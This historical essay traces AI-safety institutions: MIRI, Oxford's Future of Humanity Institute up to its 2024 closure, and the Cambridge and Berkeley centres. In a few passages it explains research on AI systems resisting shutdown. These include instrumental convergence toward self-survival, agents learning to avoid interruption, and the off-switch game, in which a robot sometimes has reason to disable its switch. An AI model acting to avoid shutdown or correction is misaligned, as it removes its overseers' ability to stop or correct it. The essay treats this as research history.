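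MIRI (2013) said it was cutting back on outreach because it was not clear that more would do much good, and because universities had begun to do it better. The Oxford institute was addressing the public more often, and a new centre at Cambridge had attracted wide press coverage in November 2012. Both had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". MIRI, formerly a publicity organisation, now concentrated on technical research while university scholars spoke to the public.

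The institute also chose mathematics partly for academic standing. Before 2013 it had done much work on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what anyone could do about it. This work was speculative, crossed several disciplines and relied on assumptions that other scholars might reject. A well-defined mathematical problem, however, could interest mathematicians who didn't care about AI risk.

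One such problem, which MIRI called the Löbian obstacle, concerned an AI that may rewrite its own code only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old one must be sure it can trust those proofs. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The old version can avoid this problem by giving the new one a weaker proof system, but each later version then needs a weaker one still, so an AI that rewrites itself many times eventually runs out of reasoning power.

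Four researchers had an early success with a related problem at a workshop in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four designed a system that instead assigns probabilities to sentences. It can describe its own probabilities as long as it allows for a margin of error, however small. MIRI was also pleased that the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of a recent result within hours of its being posted online. A comment is not an endorsement, but the institute's earlier work had rarely received such attention.

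It was less certain that mathematicians were the right audience. In October 2013 Karnofsky discussed the strategy with Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and two technically trained critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript published by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser said that technical work got more traction in universities and attracted more intelligent people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the ideal skills, and did not agree that AI researchers saw reasoning about oneself as an important problem. Amodei wondered why a system that learned to see by ordinary statistical methods should be dangerous, even if nobody understood exactly how it worked inside. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute was not reaching the people likely to build AI, and if Steinhardt and Amodei were right, the new strategy could win over mathematicians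 without solving that problem.

### The 2013 outreach review

At the end of 2013, Muehlhauser reviewed the outreach MIRI had continued to do and found that indirect outreach had worked better than direct outreach. The table gives his main figures.

| Outreach in 2013 | Audience | Result, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| New website | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 for the old site | "Clearly worthwhile" |
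| Two events in the Bay Area | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI | No major press stories, though MIRI invited journalists |
| Talks at two universities and three companies | About 145 people in all | No specific evidence of value beyond keeping in touch with supporters |
| Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 people | Some donations |
| Paperbacks of the novel's first 17 chapters | At least 2,500 copies, given to schools, universities and companies | Perhaps 100 to 400 people a month going on to read the novel online |

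The last estimate relied on traffic to the novel's website. The paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, so anyone who wanted to continue would go straight to that chapter online. Excluding the first ten chapters and new ones, chapter 17 had the most visits.

Muehlhauser's main evidence, however, came from conversations. When he noticed someone doing something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or contributing research, he usually asked how they had become involved. He then traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends or their writing. The most common first contact was the novel, followed by the Sequences.

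The count left out everyone who had read the novel and done nothing, as any count of people already won over does. This would matter little to MIRI if reaching readers took little money and little of Yudkowsky's time, since MIRI needed to get the most recruits it could from both. But Muehlhauser did not compare how much money and time each recruit had taken, and Yudkowsky's months of writing were probably the largest part of the total.

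The year 2013 was also a poor one for the comparison because it had no Summit, so Muehlhauser was comparing a popular novel with a few talks to fewer than 200 people in total. Tracing people to their first contact favoured the novel further, because someone who read it in 2010, went to a Summit in 2011 and gave money in 2012 would count as the novel's success even if the Summit had persuaded them to give. And some of the novel's readers, who presumably included many young people interested in science and argument, would have found LessWrong or Bostrom's work without it.

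The best evidence for Muehlhauser's theory comes from the Effective Altruism Summit, where MIRI made its case about AI directly to people who already cared about doing good and thinking carefully, and received donations. He knew of no donations from similar talks elsewhere. Fifty people are too few to prove much, and effective altruists may just be more generous. Still, the result suggests that direct outreach persuaded an audience that indirect outreach had prepared, in which case MIRI needed both.

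Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Singularity Wars* says that its author discovered the institute through its website in 2005 and at first saw no need for another way of recruiting, but came to accept that the rationality work had done a much better job of it. A reply to the article noted that useful people had also come through the writings on AI, among them Louie Helm, then MIRI's deputy director, but said there had not been enough of them. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings and the novel with helping them decide to enter the field. Transformer is a more independent source, although it too leaves out the people who read these works and went elsewhere.

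The novel and the essays almost certainly brought useful people to AI risk. It is much less clear whether they did so better than the Summit, or whether another organisation could do the same without Yudkowsky. MIRI could have learned more by sending the paperbacks to a random half of a list of universities and comparing later workshop applications from the two halves. Muehlhauser said he was collecting more data, which he thought could overturn his conclusions but probably wouldn't. In the meantime, MIRI planned to give Yudkowsky more time for the novel.

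### The research years to 2022

Thirty-five researchers attended the five workshops MIRI held in 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were assistant professors or above, and almost all were under 30. In the second half of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops. About half of the 23 applicants who had already attended one had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. By December it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

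Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had made as much public progress on friendly AI that year as in the previous 12 years combined. The estimate was subjective, but it supports Karnofsky's complaint about the earlier years, which by Muehlhauser's count had produced only three somewhat technical papers, besides some philosophical and non-technical writing. The top researchers he approached still commonly objected that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

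MIRI's most notable later result was "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues published it in 2016, and it was the kind of formal work that critics had asked for. "Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the statements. It gives a procedure for setting the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Over time, the procedure learns to recognise patterns in which statements are true, often well before it can prove them.

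MIRI had more success with funders. GiveWell Labs, the project for which Karnofsky had considered the institute in 2012, became Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. These grants from an early critic's foundation are some evidence in MIRI's favour, though Muehlhauser had by then gone to work at Open Philanthropy.

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, in case others misused it. The Singularity Institute had given a similar reason in 2011 for avoiding patents. The policy may have been prudent, but other scholars could not check or cite unpublished results, so MIRI gave up much of the academic attention that its mathematics was supposed to attract. MIRI also paused its public communications in 2022 and resumed public outreach the following year.

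## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

When MIRI cut back on outreach in 2013, it expected university scholars, including those at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to address the public instead. Nick Bostrom had started the institute in 2005 with enough money to pay a few people for three years. It had about 40 staff at its peak and produced a bestseller on AI risk before Oxford closed it in 2024.

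Nearly every detailed account of the institute relies on people who worked there. The fullest history is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and many of his former colleagues, but Oxford did not answer his detailed questions. The magazine that published his article discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also the institute's largest donor.

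### A three-year grant

In the early 2000s Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He learned through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who wrote about the future, was planning to fund research on it at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraising office. Former staff like to say that he won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), Bostrom thinks there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the institute.

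Bostrom's Oxford post was useful to him before the institute existed, because Martin had already chosen the university. Martin's school of research institutes at Oxford gave the institute only £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, which was less than the Singularity Institute was spending in 2011. The school also encouraged its researchers to ask how their work could change anything, and was willing to support policy outreach around the world if they had an answer. The university itself wanted some outreach.

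The institute also had to do a good deal of research on other subjects. Bostrom could pay only three researchers, and Sandberg recalls strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as such. The institute sometimes studied less relevant topics just for the funding. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, so candidates also needed publications that those members could follow. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities. In a comment from the period that Sandberg quotes, someone complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

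The institute published a great deal under this pressure. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. By Muehlhauser's count, the Singularity Institute wrote three somewhat technical papers in its first 12 years. The comparison favours Oxford because much of its output had nothing to do with AI, but a philosopher or an official who looked up the institute would at least have found a normal academic record.

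Bostrom's group also did outreach from the beginning. In November 2006 it helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog that led to LessWrong, so some of the indirect outreach that MIRI later valued highly began on a blog with Oxford backing. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom co-edited a book of essays on the same subject. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge handbook on AI, which gave Yudkowsky a place in the academic literature he had not had before.

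### Where the money came from

The table lists the main grants and donations in Sandberg's report.

| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Starting grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Study of long-range technological change |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to the same study |
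| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Study of errors that insurers might share |
| Before 2016 | A few private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | AI safety research |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | General support |

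Taking Amlin's money was one of the institute's early compromises. Insurers all used the same few models to estimate losses from disasters, so a flaw in one model could hurt the whole industry at once. Bostrom's researchers studied this risk for Amlin and designed a way to score it. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute, which later passed it to another Oxford group.

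Open Philanthropy removed the need for such projects. Its two grants came to about £14.9 million, more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given between 2005 and 2016. The 2018 grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. It also made the institute dependent on a single funder, though that funder shared the institute's aims and let it choose its own research.

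### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole project. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote papers on questions from them. In January 2011 the institute circulated an early manuscript at its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

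Bostrom published two of the book's central claims in an academic journal in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining more resources and ensuring their own survival.

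His best-known example, a machine that makes paperclips, resembles his earlier example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Harming people isn't the paperclip machine's goal, but it can make more paperclips if it has more metal and nobody turns it off. If both theses are true, designers can't rely on intelligence to make a system safe. They have to give it the right goals, or find a way to control it, before it becomes too powerful to correct.

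*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. The New Yorker published a long profile of Bostrom in 2015, and that October he briefed a United Nations committee. Technology leaders visited the institute's offices, and people outside the field began sending the university small donations for the institute.

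Sandberg credits the book with the sharp rise in funding. It probably helped, but AI was also advancing much faster than most experts had expected, which would have made donors more interested even without the book. MIRI had no bestseller and no university behind it, yet Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million in 2017, more than it gave the Oxford institute that year. The institute did not pull far ahead of MIRI until 2018.

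### Was it outreach or scholarship?

*Superintelligence* has features of both public outreach and academic work. Bostrom developed the book over five years among other researchers and tested parts of it in journals. He also opened it with a fable in which sparrows look for an owl's egg so that the owl can help them build nests, without first working out how to tame an owl. Sandberg describes the book mainly as research, but adds that it could also count as popular science.

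In the same year as *Superintelligence*, Armstrong published *Smarter Than Us*, a book on the same subject more clearly aimed at general readers. Sandberg mentions no comparable success for it. One pair of books can't prove much, but *Superintelligence* evidently sold for reasons other than being easy to read. Bostrom's Oxford position probably made reviewers and executives more willing to take strange ideas seriously. Yudkowsky had made similar arguments for years without such a position, but he also had not set them out in a single systematic book, so it is hard to say how much the position contributed.

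Despite the book's fame, many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. The institute's researchers responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make the technical field credible. In 2016, for example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A machine that learns by seeking rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if people interrupt it often and it loses rewards as a result. The paper showed how to design some learning methods to prevent this.

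Surveys of AI researchers were another way to gain credibility. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a small but real probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Campaigners could cite these forecasts as the opinion of the AI field instead of their own. Sandberg is more careful, stressing that the experts showed little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts.

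Oxford's philosophers seem to have been less impressed. An academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard" for the institute. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A bestseller could therefore make the institute famous without making its position at Oxford more secure.

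Publicity also took up time. Sandberg writes that the institute never had trouble attracting public attention and often worried about getting too much, which could set off "cascades of misunderstanding". One British newspaper announced a search for "three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'". An associated Oxford programme estimated that automation might put 47 per cent of jobs at risk, a figure that Sandberg says has been widely cited and misunderstood.

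The institute's ideas also met serious objections. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, who had joined the institute in 2011, criticised the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own in a 2019 report. He thought companies were more likely to build many separate AI services, which could do most of the same work with less risk. This was close to Karnofsky's earlier argument for AI "tools". Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that the picture of one machine breaking out and taking over looked outdated, though he gave Bostrom credit for backing up his public prominence with significant research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, was harsher, saying that a good part of the work was low quality and perhaps even harmful because it sorted risks into separate categories, such as AI and pandemics, instead of studying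 the institutions that produce them.

Ough raises the possibility that people such as Altman would have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, his book could have sped up the race it warned about. When Ough asked about the institute's overall effect, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

### *The Precipice* and access to governments

In March 2020, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute and a co-founder of effective altruism, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk for general readers. In it he gives rough personal estimates of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI, which makes AI the source of most of the risk.

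Some of the book's reasoning came from research papers. In 2019 Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall used the length of humanity's past to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Human beings have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a one per cent chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly much lower, and most of the danger must come from people. Such estimates are distorted because only survivors can look back at their own record, and the institute had spent years studying this effect.

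The book appeared as the coronavirus pandemic was making officials more interested in disasters. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Ord also advised the office of the UN secretary-general and wrote a section of the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*.

Sandberg lists many other contacts with governments. Parliament invited eight of the institute's staff to present their work. Two of them, Nick Beckstead and Ord, wrote a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser in 2014. Snyder-Beattie represented the institute at a UN meeting on biological weapons in 2017, and the Finnish foreign ministry co-organised a workshop on existential risk. Several junior researchers worked in government on temporary postings. During the pandemic, the institute's staff set up a forecasting service that advised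 officials from several countries and had 10,000 users a day.

Most of this amounts to access to officials who were willing to listen. The clearest effects are on what ministers said. Johnson's quotation is one example, although he used that speech mainly to press for action on climate change. In another speech, the Paymaster General, a government minister, praised *Future Proof*, a 2021 report co-written by the institute's staff on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Sandberg does not name a law, budget or new agency that resulted from these contacts, or a recommendation that ministers adopted. He also acknowledges that the pandemic had made decision-makers far more attentive to global risks, so some of the invitations in 2020 and 2021 might have gone to any credible group already working on disasters.

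### The freeze and the closure

The institute was at its largest just before the pandemic. In 2018 it had started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for doctoral students. Its offices were so full that staff squeezed desks into every available space. In 2019, staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document, and many suggested some form of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze.

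In 2020, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, apart from occasional exceptions that the institute negotiated. A large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes first to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and then to the freeze. Even approved money was slow to arrive. After the funder and the university had agreed to one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could use it, an amount of work that staff jokingly named "the Oxford".

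The delays also affected research. Jan Kulveit, who led the pandemic forecasting, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. Donors offered him money, but he needed to hire software engineers from outside the university, and accepting the grant proved too difficult. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

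By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. That summer some staff hoped for money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire behind the FTX Future Fund. His business collapsed in the autumn, and the collapse damaged the reputation of people close to effective altruism.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he said that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear that statement. He published the email because he had learned that Émile Torres had found it. Torres, a co-author of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, is a critic of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's work helped to shape that view.

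Bostrom apologised and called the email disgusting. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can cause differences in cognitive ability, and that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to such differences between groups. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some of the institute's staff disapproved of the apology, and a former member told Ough that the affair had further damaged the institute's reputation.

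The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. They could get no answers about the institute's future, because the university would discuss it only with him, as director. In August 2023 a representative told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university technician who needed his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

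### Why Oxford closed it

In its final statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. Oxford has said very little. In a statement to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduced in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), it called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had cited a lack of administrative capacity and had denied that his email had anything to do with the decision.

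The order of events supports part of that denial. Neither scandal can explain the freeze, which began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and more than two years before Bostrom published the email. The scandals may have left the institute with less support when the faculty decided about the contracts, but nobody has produced evidence that they changed the decision.

Former staff mostly describe a fast-moving group inside a very slow organisation. Bostrom said that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, while he wanted to hire people quickly for subjects that kept changing. It was nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher from another discipline. Several of his colleagues told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and they believed the faculty meant to throttle their work. The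 chair declined to comment, so this account comes from only one side.

Some of the institute's staff also blame its leadership. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator there, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the bill. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more independence, and staff say this was badly received.

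Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it had set the institute back by about a year.

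Sandberg criticises the faculty at length, which makes his admissions about the institute somewhat more credible. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics, and that it several times made serious mistakes by misjudging how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He also thinks it kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. A comment in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* likened it to a fish that had outgrown its hole in a reef and could only enlarge the hole by upsetting its neighbours.

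Both explanations are probably right, and each problem made the other worse. The institute had become larger than the faculty that was supposed to administer it. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30 per cent of them, so it constantly needed new appointments from an office that was slow to make them. When staff looked for ways around the rules, they gave the faculty more work and less reason to help.

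Oxford's treatment of similar groups suggests that the subject of Bostrom's institute was not the main problem. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, also studied large questions about the future, and it outlived Bostrom's institute. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with an entirely different staff.

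Bostrom's colleagues looked for ways to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and moving to the physics faculty. They could also have left the university, as the governance team had, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

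### Sandberg's advice to imitators

Sandberg ends his report with advice for anyone who wants to build a similar institute. He thinks long-term money with few conditions is more valuable than a large sum, and the unspent grant supports this view. He recommends hiring people for their ideas, without insisting on the usual credentials, and giving them short contracts, since Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. He would hold as few planning meetings as possible and choose administrators who understand the research. He also advises finding friendly people elsewhere in the university who can help the institute and the university understand each other.

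Sandberg says that a founder should shield eccentric researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring institutional politics, but it is hard to do both. The institute tried to protect its researchers from university business, and Bostrom protected his own time most of all. A former operations manager said she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. That may have been good for his thinking, but a director who avoids interruptions is badly placed to keep a faculty's support. Following Sandberg's advice presumably requires someone senior who enjoys dealing with the politics.

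### Alumni and offshoots

Many of the institute's people kept working on the same problems elsewhere. Jan Leike, who spent time there, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment work at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of the institute's research scholars built a widely used test of whether AI models give truthful answers. Ough also credits Grace, Evans and others with starting the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' views on how AI will develop. He counts dozens of other alumni at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

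The institute also passed research topics on to others. Towards the end, Robert Long led a programme on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. In 2023 he and a large group of scientists and philosophers published a method for checking AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness, and the New York Times covered it.

Ough believes that a field of AI governance would still have developed without the institute, but later and with less expertise. That seems plausible, though nobody can say how much later. Several of these people might have come to AI safety through LessWrong or MIRI, and the companies that hired them would have needed safety researchers anyway. The institute's contribution was probably greatest before about 2015, when few other places paid researchers to do such work.

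By 2025 Sandberg had joined a research centre in Stockholm, and Armstrong had co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI. Ord had moved to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.

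## Research centres at Cambridge and Berkeley

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow when he set up his institute at Oxford. The next two university centres had much more senior founders. Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016.

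### Cambridge: publicity first, money later

Rees, an astrophysicist, was Master of Trinity College, Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, so journalists and ministers would listen to him. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy and could work on getting a centre approved. Tallinn had money and already knew most of the people working on AI risk.

The project's founders openly wanted to use the university's name. Their launch statement, reposted by The Kurzweil Library as *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, proposed to direct "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the reputation its scientists had earned, towards the survival of the human species. They had not yet written a prospectus.

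The press covered the launch widely in November 2012, and MIRI soon cited that coverage as a reason to leave outreach to universities. But the founders had announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, as a manager on part-time loan from the Oxford institute wrote nine months later in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Price had asked the Oxford institute to help him raise money. In January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with the economist Partha Dasgupta as one of the lead applicants. Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers joined the advisory board.

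Tallinn's seed donation paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and the time staff spent writing grant applications. An existing Cambridge centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to host the new centre. The manager hoped to hire a full research team the next spring if the European bid succeeded.

In his study of nanotechnology, Muehlhauser warned against this approach of putting famous names and newspaper articles before research. Yet Cambridge's scientists do not seem to have attacked the centre as chemists attacked Drexler. Rees is probably part of the reason, since a former president of the Royal Society is hard to dismiss as an outsider to science. The centre also did not claim a new technology that would compete with anyone's research.

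The larger sums came from general research charities. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the centre's first big programme, on managing extreme technological risks. In late 2015 the Leverhulme Trust promised £10 million over ten years for a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with Price as its first director. It studies the effects of AI on society more broadly, in the near and distant future, and has had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

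This money is better evidence of credibility than most grants in the field, because neither charity was among the small group of donors already convinced about AI risk. That group gave the first Cambridge centre fairly little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn financed, had given it just over $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

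In 2023 Cambridge made both centres part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the historian Matthew Connelly became director of the older one. The Leverhulme Trust's original ten-year grant to the younger centre ends in 2026. Unless the trust has extended it, the centre now has to find other funding.

### Berkeley: a founder from inside AI

Russell's standing was more specific to AI than Rees's. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Muehlhauser cited in 2012 as evidence that AI researchers took the risk seriously. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to CHAI's *Our People*. AI researchers who had learned the subject from Russell's textbook could dismiss him less easily than they could dismiss Bostrom, a philosopher.

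Russell also planned to wait for substantial new funding before announcing a centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). He already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the US military's research agency, but he had committed or would soon commit most of this money. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

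The foundation thought Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. It expected that a centre would make AI safety easier for researchers to learn about, and hoped that a well-funded one at a major university would secure the subject's place within AI. But it gave only a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

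The grant went further than it would have at Oxford because Russell's main collaborators were already professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. The centre did not have to create posts for them, so it could spend the money on students, postdoctoral researchers and running costs.

Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in 2019 for students and postdocs. In January 2021 it recommended a further $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Its grants to the centre had reached more than $17.1 million by June 2022, as EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds about $120,000. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided about 95 per cent of the three funders' total.

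Some of the support goes to an outside nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, instead of the university. Open Philanthropy gave it $705,000, partly so that it could hire machine learning researchers to work with the centre. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes another $500,000 for interns. The nonprofit also employs Russell's assistant. The Oxford institute had lost years to slow appointments, and hiring through an outside employer is one way to avoid that problem.

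### Assistance games

Most AI research assumes that a machine should achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it is the source of the danger from AI, because people rarely state their objectives completely. His present-day example is a social media feed that is optimised for "engagement" and pushes its users towards extremes.

He proposes instead that the machine should aim to give people the future they want, be uncertain what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence about it. His group expressed this mathematically as an "assistance game", in which a human and a robot share a goal but only the human knows what it is.

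In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers used a version of the game to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead at once, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the gain is zero. But if it proposes the plan and leaves the off switch working, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected gain rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot serves its own goal best by leaving the switch alone.

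The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure the plan is good, and the owner makes the wrong choice one time in five. Going ahead is now worth 9 points and waiting only 7.5, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. Russell therefore claims only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

Research on assistance games was much closer to what AI researchers already did than MIRI's work on self-trusting proof systems was. Several of Russell's colleagues studied how robots learn from people, and assistance games extended that work.

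In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) wrote that the new approach had to become normal in mainstream AI and not stay within a "small and cloistered AI safety community". The centre therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences. Russell believes these papers helped make AI safety respectable.

The centre reported 54 papers for the 18 months to the end of 2021. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted another 32 by student researchers in the year to April 2023. As at Oxford, the publication lists include many papers that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as those on general methods for training robots and a model for diagnosing hepatitis B. But they also include a paper in which researchers beat a Go program that plays better than any human. They used a strategy that no human player would fall for, which showed that a very capable system can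 still fail badly. A leading conference accepted the paper, and the *Financial Times* covered the result.

Mainstream AI developers have not adopted Russell's approach, however. Companies built chatbots from large neural networks, which, as Russell wrote, work on unknown principles. Nobody can yet prove much about such systems, so the centre's theory is hardest to apply to the most important current AI.

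### What happened to the students

In April 2022 the Berkeley centre had nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Its website lists 15 former doctoral students, though the list omits some graduates and some entries are out of date.

| Where they went | Number | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 6 | Google DeepMind (2), OpenAI (2), Meta, Cruise |
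| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | FAR AI (2), Center for AI Safety, METR, MATS |
| Universities | 3 | MIT, Princeton, Stanford |
| Own company | 1 | Hortus AI |

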